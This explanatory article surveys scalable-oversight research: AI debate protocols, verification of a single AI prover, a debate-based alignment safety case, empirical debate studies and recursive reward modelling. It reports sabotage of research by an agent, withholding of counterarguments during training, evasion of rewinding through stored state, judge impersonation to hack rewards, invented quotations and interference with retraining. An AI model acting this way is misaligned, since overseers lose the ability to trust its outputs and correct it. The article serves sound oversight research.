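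Under this condition, the honest debater wins with a probability of at least 3/5. If the debate were repeated 101 times, the majority verdict would be right about 98% of the time. The number of questions the judge asks grows with K² but does not depend on the length of the computation. Even so, with K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one objection. Constants in such proofs are usually far larger than practice requires, and the researchers' machine-checked version uses different ones. But the theorem alone does not show that a handful of human judgements would be enough.

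It also requires Alice to write out the entire argument in steps that people can judge, which may be impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 post about this work, explains that an AI system may learn shortcuts that people cannot follow, and that the version of its reasoning they can follow may be far longer. If the system needs a million steps and the human version needs the square of that, Alice has to write a trillion steps.

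Alice could save work by writing only the system's own million steps and expanding a step when Bob disputes it. But she can then include steps that neither debater knows how to verify, one of which is false, so the problem of obfuscated arguments returns. The post discusses letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem that her argument relies on. In the RSA case, he could multiply two primes he chooses and ask a fresh copy of Alice which range contains a factor. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she bluffs. This test fails when nobody can make up a suitable problem together with its answer, as in the post's example based on a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data in a way that is hard to reverse. Alice might also admit that she can't solve Bob's problem, and nobody had proved that this should count against her original argument.

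### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

In prover-estimator debate, which appeared in 2025, Bob estimates probabilities instead of having to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer directly. Bob also estimates at the start how likely the original claim is to be true, and Alice gets a small reward that is larger, on average, the more his estimate favours her answer. After that, she gains points only if she correctly predicts the direction of an error in Bob's probabilities, shown either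 by an inconsistency between rounds or by the final comparison with human judgement.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that subclaim into ten in the same way, he gives each part a 1% chance of being false, and after a third split, 0.1%. They are then at the level of 1,000 steps, and Alice has still not found a probability that is badly wrong, so Bob can win without locating the error.

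Bob can use the same tactic against the truth. Suppose that all ten subclaims are true and that Alice's conclusion needs every one of them. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This implies that the conclusion is certainly false, so he is completely wrong about it, but he is off by only ten percentage points on each subclaim. Alice can expose an error of at most ten points, and Bob can shrink it further in the next round.

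An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that is less sensitive to changes in its parts. The authors call a step of an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. When a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, the highest possible value for ten subclaims. Their example of a stable claim is that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

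If Alice's argument is stable and she can answer every question it raises, the theorem guarantees her an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth to which the argument splits. With d = 3, this minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10.

The protocol needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. If an argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it whether its conclusion is true or false, because the protocol cannot distinguish the two cases. An honest Alice may then lose a debate she should have won, which is a failure of completeness. A dishonest Alice gains nothing by choosing an unstable argument, so the protocol remains sound. Long mathematical proofs are likely to be affected, since a single wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate only the others.

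The soundness guarantee concerns Alice's average payoff over many questions, so it doesn't ensure a right verdict in any particular debate. Under the theorem about training, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly at a suitable equilibrium of the game, which is more than 95% when ε is 0.01. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, Alice then needs to have stable arguments and be able to answer every subquestion on all but about one question in 25,600.

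The proof also shows only that a good enough Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the right answers. The authors note that nobody could run this procedure, because obtaining those answers would take exponential computing power, so training would have to find Bob some other way. They also prove that this Bob is not much larger than Alice, but the size bound depends on how finely she splits her claims. It includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten.

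An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem. The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, while the corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim separately. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors.

### Checking a single AI system

Every protocol so far relies on a second AI system to expose the first one's lies. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that this requires two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, when developers may not know whether they can trust either. Advocates of debate would reply that training is supposed to produce the truthful one, but Chen and colleagues want to avoid assuming that it does.

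Complexity theorists have long known how one powerful prover can convince a weak verifier of any fact in PSPACE. But those proofs rely on an exact mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has such a description of human judgement. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that when an oracle is a random function, no proof system lets a verifier efficiently check every computation that consults it, so no proof system can do this for all oracles. The result holds even if the verifier can question the prover at length and cheating provers have limited computing power.

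A computation might ask a million yes-or-no questions and report whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. One false answer reverses the result, and the other answers don't reveal the error. Without an opponent to point out the false answer, the verifier has to check all million.

Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. If it tolerates 1%, a prover must falsify more than 1% of the answers to change the output. A verifier who checks 100 answers at random has a 63% chance of catching at least one false answer, and 300 checks raise that chance to 95%. The number of checks needed is on the order of one divided by the tolerance, so about 100 here, whether the computation makes a thousand oracle queries or a billion.

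The prover must not be able to change its answers after learning which ones the verifier will check. In the most efficient version, the prover first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the full list of questions and answers, which would expose any later change. It then proves that the computation gives the claimed output when run with that list. The verifier chooses which entries to check only after this proof. This version is sound only against provers that cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions without cryptography, which require more work from the verifier.

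We don't yet know how many real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that depends on every single human answer would not mean much. They also suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. But their own motivating example, checking a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right, is not robust, because one bad passage should change the verdict from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". Companies and governments have lost millions through misplaced commas. In the simple form of doubly-efficient debate, the second debater, Bob, can help by pointing out such an error.

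Two papers from October 2026 extend this work. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use the fact that a developer can restore an AI model to an earlier saved state. The verifier asks the model about one answer, restores it, and asks about another, so no reply can depend on the other questions. This replaces the cryptographic fingerprint. They prove that for robust computations, after a single preprocessing stage, the number of oracle queries the verifier needs is roughly one divided by the tolerance, ignoring logarithmic factors. A cheating model gets a false output accepted at most a third of the time, even with unlimited computing power, and repeating the protocol lowers that figure. They also see an advantage in avoiding unproved cryptographic assumptions, which are under growing scrutiny because of AI.

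The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier does not restore. A model with access to the internet or a shared file system might save a record of earlier questions there, so the proof applies only if the developer has properly isolated the model.

Guan and colleagues also ran the protocol. The oracle was the sparse digit classifier that served as the judge in the 2018 MNIST debates, and the largest computation queried it about 67 million times. Across all sizes, the verifier made a median of about 76 queries, and its chance of accepting a false output was below one in a trillion. At a tolerance of 1% wrong answers, random checks alone would need about 2,800 queries to be that reliable, which suggests that the test computations tolerated a much larger share. The protocol became faster than redoing the computation once the computation required about seven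 million oracle queries. The experiment shows that the method runs, but with a small program as the oracle rather than a person.

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask whether a verifier could check a result without learning the confidential data behind it. For example, a prospective partner may want evidence that an AI-designed drug molecule binds to its target, but the molecule's structure is a trade secret. The laboratory test is the oracle in this example. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız prove that no protocol can provide such a check for every computation with an oracle, even if the verifier may spend much longer than the computation takes.

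Their proof uses a secret that passes a long series of tests, each of which requires naming the secret. If the verifier never runs the tests on the secret, a cheating prover can pick a random candidate and convince her that it passed. If she runs them, she learns the secret. The result extends to debate. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it, and if only the honest one knows it, the original difficulty remains.

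Chiesa and colleagues avoid this problem by having the oracle attach a digital signature to each answer. The prover can then show that it holds properly signed answers without revealing them. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, this gives private and efficient verification for every computation with an oracle, whether or not the computation is robust. But everyone has to trust whoever signs the answers, such as the laboratory, to sign only genuine ones and to keep the signing key secret.

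### What "correct" means in these theorems

When the oracle is human judgement, these theorems define the correct answer as the output of a computation that consults that judgement. In the caffeine example, Alice predicts how many people will say that a study has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, the judge polls people, and Alice wins if her prediction was close enough. Nobody establishes whether the study is flawed. The 2024 paper on doubly-efficient debate acknowledges this and aims for decisions that actual people would agree with. That aim is reasonable for matters of taste, but it leaves a specification gap on matters of fact, since people can agree on a wrong answer.

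Suppose 60 of 100 studies find that caffeine helps, but 30 of those 60 share a subtle flaw that nearly everyone overlooks. If people recognised the flaw, the analysis would keep 70 studies, and only 30 of them would favour caffeine. Because people overlook it, the analysis keeps all 100 and finds a majority in favour. A debater who knows about the flaw and predicts that people will recognise it loses to one who predicts the usual mistake. The protocol then gives the wrong answer even though the theorem holds, and polling more people would only confirm that answer. Bob could try explaining the flaw first, but his explanation would become part of the question, and under the theorem, whatever people answered would again count as correct.

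*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* mentions Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him great power. Legislators passed the laws without realising what those phrases did. In a debate, a rival drafter could point to the phrases, but the legislators would still have to understand what the phrases meant.

The conditions in the theorems offer some protection. If a computation tolerates 1% wrong answers and people are wrong on less than 1% of the questions in it, its output is the one that perfect judges would have produced. But Alice influences which questions these are when she proposes the plan. People who are wrong about one question in 1,000 overall could be wrong about most of the questions in a plan that training selected for high approval. The condition on K in doubly-efficient debate protects even less against this. It limits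 the effect of slight errors on every question, but a single question that everybody gets wrong makes the bound useless.

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras posed the open problem of whether their results extend to an oracle that is wrong about some questions. Two years later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still hoped for future protocols that reduce systematic errors in human judgement. Until someone finds one, an argument that debate makes an AI system safe, such as the UK AI Security Institute's sketched safety case, needs separate evidence that people judge the final questions well.

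Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not determine what else a debate conveys. Debaters can often choose which true claims to present and how to frame them, and so may influence the judge's beliefs about other things.

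## A safety case built on debate, and the evidence for its premises

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe to use in a particular setting. Its writers break this claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence such as a test result or a proof. They also list possibilities that would defeat the argument if true. Safety-critical industries have long used this method, and several AI companies have committed to producing safety cases, or something similar, for future systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases for justifying systems after they have been developed, whereas developers in established practice use the case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

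In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a possible safety case for a system trained by debate. They wrote it for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, partly to find out which evidence was missing, and did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument from it.

In their scenario, an AI company uses a somewhat superhuman agent to do AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, and the agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The main danger in this scenario is that the agent might sabotage the research by faking data, running misleading experiments or hiding bugs in its code.

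The safety case has to show that the agent makes mistakes at most a small fraction ε of the time. Buhl and colleagues call such an agent honest, but they define honesty as giving correct answers, so their argument is about truthfulness and does not depend on what the agent believes.

### Six premises

| Premise | What has to hold | Truth or verdict? | The authors' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A debate that explored every argument would reach the truth | Truth | Theory supports it, but they want better protocols |
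| No obfuscated arguments | Real debates end as that exhaustive debate would | Verdict | Open, though they are optimistic |
| Exploration guarantees | Debaters do not hold back winning strategies during training | Verdict | Open, and "a major gap" |
| Good human input | People judge the final questions well enough | Truth | Open, and among the hardest parts |
| Online training | The agent keeps playing as well in use as it did in training | Verdict | Straightforward if developers set it up correctly |
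| Tolerable errors | A few mistakes cannot cause serious harm | Neither: it concerns consequences | Plausible here, but not for the most dangerous systems |

The exhaustive debate in the table is an imaginary procedure called M. It produces every possible argument and counterargument, and a judge rules on every line of argument. No one could run it in practice. But if trained debaters give nearly the same answers as M, and M's answers are nearly always true, then the debaters' answers are nearly always true. A mathematical proof could establish the first premise, but the second is a hypothesis about how reliably arguments and human judgement lead to true answers.

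M could fail even with excellent judges. Experienced researchers often sense which experiment is worth running without being able to give a step-by-step argument for it, and M would miss truths of that kind. It could also accept a false conclusion if a word changes its meaning between subclaims, as "the iceberg" did in the physics debates. Cross-examination can expose this, but the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which does not catch it. The authors hope that a later protocol will combine the two. They also leave blank the box for evidence that research questions are stable enough for prover-estimator debate to answer.

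Exploration guarantees address a different risk, that a model could produce a good counterargument but withhold it throughout training to keep people from learning about it. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so the counterargument would stay hidden. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this, such as freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was already playing as well as she could.

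A commenter on UK AISI's forum version of the sketch objected that this premise contains most of the original problem. Suppose an AI knows a password that people could easily check but that training would never hit upon by chance. A guarantee strong enough to cover this case would let developers extract anything that the AI knows and they can verify. The sketch assumes a system that is not extremely superhuman, so a weaker guarantee may be enough. Even a perfect guarantee would show only that the debaters had found whatever the judge rewards.

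Whether the judge rewards true answers depends on the human input. People cannot judge every debate in training, so the sketch has a model simulate them. Errors can therefore come from people's mistaken judgements or from the model's inaccurate predictions of those judgements. Random errors should average out over training, but a shared bias would not. Another commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would end up explaining subtle truths to a judge, and expected them to compete at manipulating her instead. A co-author replied that they were also unsure, but thought recursive debate would help because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency and cannot hide it among many other claims.

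In online training, debates continue while the company uses the agent. Debaters argue over every answer and action, and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the results. This should stop the agent from drifting away from what debate rewards, but it also preserves any blind spot the judges have.

### What tolerating errors changes

Because the case tolerates some mistakes, the overseer does not have to certify each answer. She has to certify that mistakes are rare and that no small number of them can do serious harm. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the number of decisions between retrainings, T the total number of decisions and ε′ the share that debate training gets wrong. Up to a constant factor, the total loss compared with an aligned system is then at most

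ρk√T + ρε′T

Divided by T, the first term becomes ρk/√T, which shrinks as the agent keeps working and retraining. The second becomes ρε′, which doesn't shrink. Mistakes that debate fails to catch therefore continue to do harm, so the company has to keep ρ small by limiting what one decision can do.

For sabotage, the safety case compares the number of bad actions in a run with Z, the number an effective plot would need. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 1% of actions are bad on average and Z is 30. If the errors are independent, a run contains about ten of them, and the chance of 30 or more is around one in five million. But an agent trying to sabotage research could take 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others, and still average 1%. The developer therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run as well as a low average.

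The same difficulty affects the final check, in which a version of the model trained as a checker debates the finished paper several times. The company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of passing a false paper, three debates would pass one in 1,000 false papers. But the second and third debates don't help catch errors that all three are prone to miss.

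In the forum discussion, an author agreed that the claim about tolerable errors was the weakest part of the sketch, especially because the agent might persuade people to change the set-up or interfere with its own retraining. The claim is false by definition when a single error could be catastrophic. Online training also fails in such cases, because it corrects a mistake only after the agent makes it.

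### Weak judges who can see the whole task

The safety case needs debate to produce more accurate rewards than a weak judge could give without it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this step on its own in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). One model, the proposer, solved a task and argued for its solution. A critic, played by the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, the judge, saw the task, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

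The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Debater and judge | Tasks | Solved alone by debater / judge | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
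| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

For the three pairs that improved, debate reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving a wrong solution is the more harmful kind of error in training, because rewarding wrong answers teaches the model to produce more of them.

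Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. Among its correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had done its own verification in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. In the other cases with a critic, it accepted the critic's opinion without checking it. The researchers acknowledge that, with only five pairs, this explanation of when debate helps is still a hypothesis.

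Two details limit what the result shows about debate as a game. The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain, and further rounds made no measurable difference. The judges that benefited also ended up within three points of the critic's accuracy. They were relying on the judgement of a critic that was free to agree with the proposer and got no reward for winning. The experiment is good evidence for asking an independent second model, but it doesn't test whether competition makes that model reliable.

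### Lacking a text and lacking ability

Many earlier experiments gave the judge a different handicap. In 2024 Khan and others had models debate questions about a passage that the judge could not read. Debate helped, and human judges reached 88% accuracy. The same year, Kenton and others tested weak judges on tasks where nothing was hidden from them, including mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains or none. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage on reading questions also weakens once the judge can see the passage. This suggests that the debaters had helped the judge mostly by finding evidence.

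A judge who cannot see a text can usually understand the decisive sentence once somebody quotes it. The MNIST judge, with its hidden pixels, was in a similar position. But the overseer of a superhuman system may have all of the code or proof and still be unable to tell whether a step is right, and quoting more of it will not help her. Experiments with hidden texts show that debaters can direct a judge's attention, but they provide little evidence about whether debate can help her judge reasoning she cannot follow.

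Debate may even be a poor format for the weakest judges, who most need help. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compared debate with a cooperative protocol in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The cooperative protocol did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger tiers of judges. The comparison used a single pair of advisers.

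### What happens when debaters train against the judge

Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on the judges' verdicts, so they could not see whether the verdicts would stay accurate once a model had learned to exploit them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on a judge's verdicts. Alice, a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller, fixed model judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. In the baseline, Alice received a reward whenever the judge approved. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a critique and gained whatever reward Alice lost.

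Without Bob, Alice learned to manipulate the judge by adding comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, she did this in about 90% of cases, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts tracked the right answers for much longer, and Alice largely kept the accuracy she had gained. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

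This is the most direct support so far for the premise that debate training rewards correct answers, but the result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words worked, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error.

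One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward favoured attacking them, and by late in training he rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Alice's accuracy still held up better with Bob than without him, and letting her reply helped further.

In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to train Bob. Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions well, but improved slowly when the task was to convince the judge of the right verdict. If this pattern holds more widely, completeness could fail even when an honest debater can identify the right answer.

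### People as judges

The premise about good human input needs evidence from people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19. These participants judged whether claims from a set of 121 were true, for example whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Each judge gave an initial answer, had three rounds with either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant arguing for a randomly chosen side, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

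Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with a consultant. Among sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2). The design somewhat favours debate, because a consultant who has to defend a falsehood half the time is a weak comparison. The AI systems also had reference sources to draw on, so the judges were at a disadvantage partly because they lacked information.

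*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage. The debaters, both Claude Opus 4.5, had no privileged access to the answers but were more capable than the judges. The 507 participants, spread over five conditions, judged pairs of statements about obscure scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

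In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy produced no improvement. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so more than half of the rise would have occurred if the debates had only made judges unsure enough to guess. Majority votes of several judges were more accurate, rising from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it. Neither post-debate figure is close to the reliability that a small ε requires, though a safety case could use better-trained judges with more time.

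The safety case also relies on models that stand in for people, and Carro and colleagues had mixed results with such models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer therefore can't assume that a simulated judge will respond to debate as people do.

Awareness of a bias may not protect a judge from it. In the debates described in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one side's case contained a bias, and people chose that side in 121 of 196 judgements. Of the 13 whose written explanations alluded to the bias, eight still chose the biased side. Judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies chose it in only two of eight cases. These groups are too small to establish much, but the results suggest that training people to look for contradictions would be worth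 testing.

### Questions with known answers

All of these accuracy figures depend on an answer key: test cases for the programming problems, reference answers for the mathematics, and expert fact-checks for the COVID-19 claims. The safety case requires judges to be accurate about new research questions, for which no key exists. Kenton and colleagues point out that where a key does exist, a developer could train on it directly and would not need debate.

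Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy in debate only by using questions with known answers and hiding those answers from the judge. People or ordinary software could settle such questions, so they may leave out cases where everyone shares the same misconception. Buhl and colleagues list this as a possible defeater, because good human judgement in mathematics might not carry over to fields where nobody can check it. For those fields, they suggest checking whether verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases, which would not reveal a bias that nobody has noticed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used subjective questions, so it could not compute judge accuracy.

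In the DeepMind experiment, the researchers could tell without knowing any answers that Bob was winning too often, but they needed the answer key to confirm that the word limit had kept the verdicts accurate. A developer who used debate on open research questions would have to choose settings like this without that confirmation.

Answer keys can be wrong too. Elasky and colleagues found that debate transcripts exposed mismatches between the tests and the task descriptions in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and built a corrected version. In such cases debate is more accurate than the original key, but scoring against that key would count debate's correct answers as errors.

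### Would a more persuasive AI defeat the judge?

The strongest evidence that people are vulnerable comes from outside debate research. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first, listeners rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

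The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were accurate. How much listeners thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false (r = 0.05). For a safety case that needs people to reward correct answers, this insensitivity to accuracy is more worrying than the contest with champions. Among people surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

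But policy proposals have no agreed right answer, and each listener heard only one persuader. Defenders of debate can reply that their method gives every speaker an equally persuasive opponent who can point out false claims. The COVID-19 study offers some support. People who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a lone consultant argued for a falsehood, but 80–88% of the time when an opponent argued against the falsehood, depending on their initial confidence. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 33–62% of debates, so the debates moved people towards the truth more often than away from it.

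Equal persuasiveness alone does not explain that result. If accurate and inaccurate claims persuade equally well, two equally skilled debaters will cancel each other out and leave the judge guessing. Debate works only if refutation is more effective against false claims than against true ones, and remains so as both sides improve. Carro and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with hidden texts, making debaters more persuasive increased judges' accuracy. But in those experiments the honest side could point to a passage the judge could understand.

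A direct test would use factual questions that experts can answer and the listeners cannot, with the same material available to everyone. Researchers would randomly assign each listener one AI adviser or two opposing ones, and train the advisers to be increasingly persuasive while the listeners stayed the same. If the reply is right, accuracy with two advisers should hold steady or rise, even as a single adviser becomes better at convincing listeners of false answers. The advisers would have to be free to write at length, since a word limit would remove the advantage that makes AI persuasion a concern. Some questions should also have a false answer that sounds more natural than the true one, because listeners' existing beliefs help an honest adviser least on those questions.

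## Recursive reward modelling and the assumption that judging is easier than doing

Debate gives a human judge two opposing advisers and relies on their rivalry to expose errors, whereas recursive reward modelling gives her assistants. She trains the first assistants on easy tasks, and each generation then helps her train the next. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed the method at DeepMind in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), later in the same year as the debate paper.

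It builds on ordinary reward modelling, which trains two models at once:

1. An agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions, attempts a task.
2. The user looks at the result and gives feedback, for example by choosing the better of two attempts.
3. The reward model learns from her feedback to predict what she would approve of.
4. The agent learns by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model.

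The user only has to recognise a good result. She doesn't have to know how to do the task, or which of the agent's actions led to the result. But she has to keep giving feedback, because an agent can learn to exploit a reward model that is no longer being updated. Leike and colleagues describe an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's predicted score kept rising while its real score collapsed.

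For some tasks, the user can't easily recognise a good result. The paper's example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Training it requires feedback on more drafts than the user can read in full, so she first trains assistants to summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and she can judge the results herself. She then uses the assistants' reports to give feedback on the novels. In general, agent k − 1 helps her evaluate agent k, and as k grows, she does less of the evaluation herself.

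Suppose a character dies in chapter 12 and turns up alive in chapter 40. A user who read the whole book would notice, but one who relies on a plot summary will approve the novel if the summary leaves out the death, and the reward model will learn to reward such novels. Her approval therefore certifies the novel only if the reports include everything that would have changed her mind. Leike and colleagues recognise this and warn that the next agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. They suggest that one agent could propose a list of aspects to assess while another looks for omissions, though the user would then depend on the second agent to find them.

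### Two assumptions and an induction

The paper states two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. As support, it points out that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning copes well with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The second is that, for many tasks people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

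Even if judging work is easier than doing it, an overseer may not have enough time to judge it reliably. If a novel takes 2,000 hours to write and 20 hours to assess properly, assessing it is a hundred times easier, but a user with two hours will still miss things.

Leike and colleagues also say the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because the user can't evaluate a one-word answer without working it out herself. They say it holds again if she asks for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

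The argument for recursive reward modelling resembles a proof by induction. The user can judge agent 1 unaided, so she can align it with her intentions. If agent k − 1 is aligned, its help lets her judge agent k well enough to align that one too. She can therefore align every agent in the series, provided that reward modelling yields aligned agents and the accumulated errors stay within a bound. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* calls it an important open question whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next.

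They write that success is not guaranteed and that nobody should read the paper as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. They describe exploitation of flaws in the reward model as possibly the approach's greatest weakness. They also leave aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow.

### What the supporting arguments establish

To justify their ambition, Leike and colleagues prove that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories (records of everything the agent has seen and done) in which the agent behaves as the user intends. If H is not empty, some reward function makes an optimal agent stay in H with probability 1. For instance, the function could reward the agent every few steps if its history is in H and give it nothing otherwise.

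The proof is correct, but to compute this reward, someone has to tell whether a history belongs to H, which is the problem the reward function was supposed to solve. Similarly, there is a function that labels every possible program as correct or incorrect, but by Rice's theorem no algorithm computes it. The authors don't claim otherwise. They add that a reward model would need to have enough capacity to represent the function, learn it from a reasonable amount of feedback and generalise correctly to new situations. The trained agent would also have to behave close enough to optimally.

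They support the second assumption by citing the widespread belief that P differs from NP. Their example is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. With known methods this can take exponentially long, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. However, every problem in NP has a quick check by definition, so the belief doesn't show that hard tasks in general have one. As with the group of Facebook friends, nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that a network has no such trip. Many safety properties are also claims that something doesn't exist, such as "no input makes this program leak passwords".

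The paper's other argument from complexity theory concerns recursion. Each further level adds a "there is" or a "for all", much as each further turn does in debate. With two agents the formula is

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

where agent 2 proposes x, agent 1 responds with assistance y, and the user evaluates φ. Mathematicians can write practically every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers. Leike and colleagues take this to suggest that recursive reward modelling can cover a very general range of tasks.

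But the formula is true only if φ holds for every y, and the user sees only the y that her assistant gives her. If x is the novel with the resurrected character and the assistant comments on the spelling, she sees a y for which φ holds. To reach the right verdict, she needs an assistant that finds a y for which φ fails whenever there is one.

Being able to state a claim also doesn't mean that anyone can decide it. The results about NP and PSPACE concern quantifiers over strings of limited length, while mathematical statements usually range over infinitely many numbers, and no algorithm can decide all of those. Even a statement with one quantifier can be hard to settle. Mathematicians can write the Riemann hypothesis as a single "for all" followed by a condition that a computer could test for each whole number in turn, but no number of passed tests would prove it.

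### How errors build up

A simple model shows what the condition on errors demands. Suppose that every level makes mistakes of its own on 1% of tasks and also passes on c times the error rate of its assistant:

eₖ = 0.01 + c × eₖ₋₁

| Share of errors passed on (c) | Error rate after 5 levels | Error rate after 10 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
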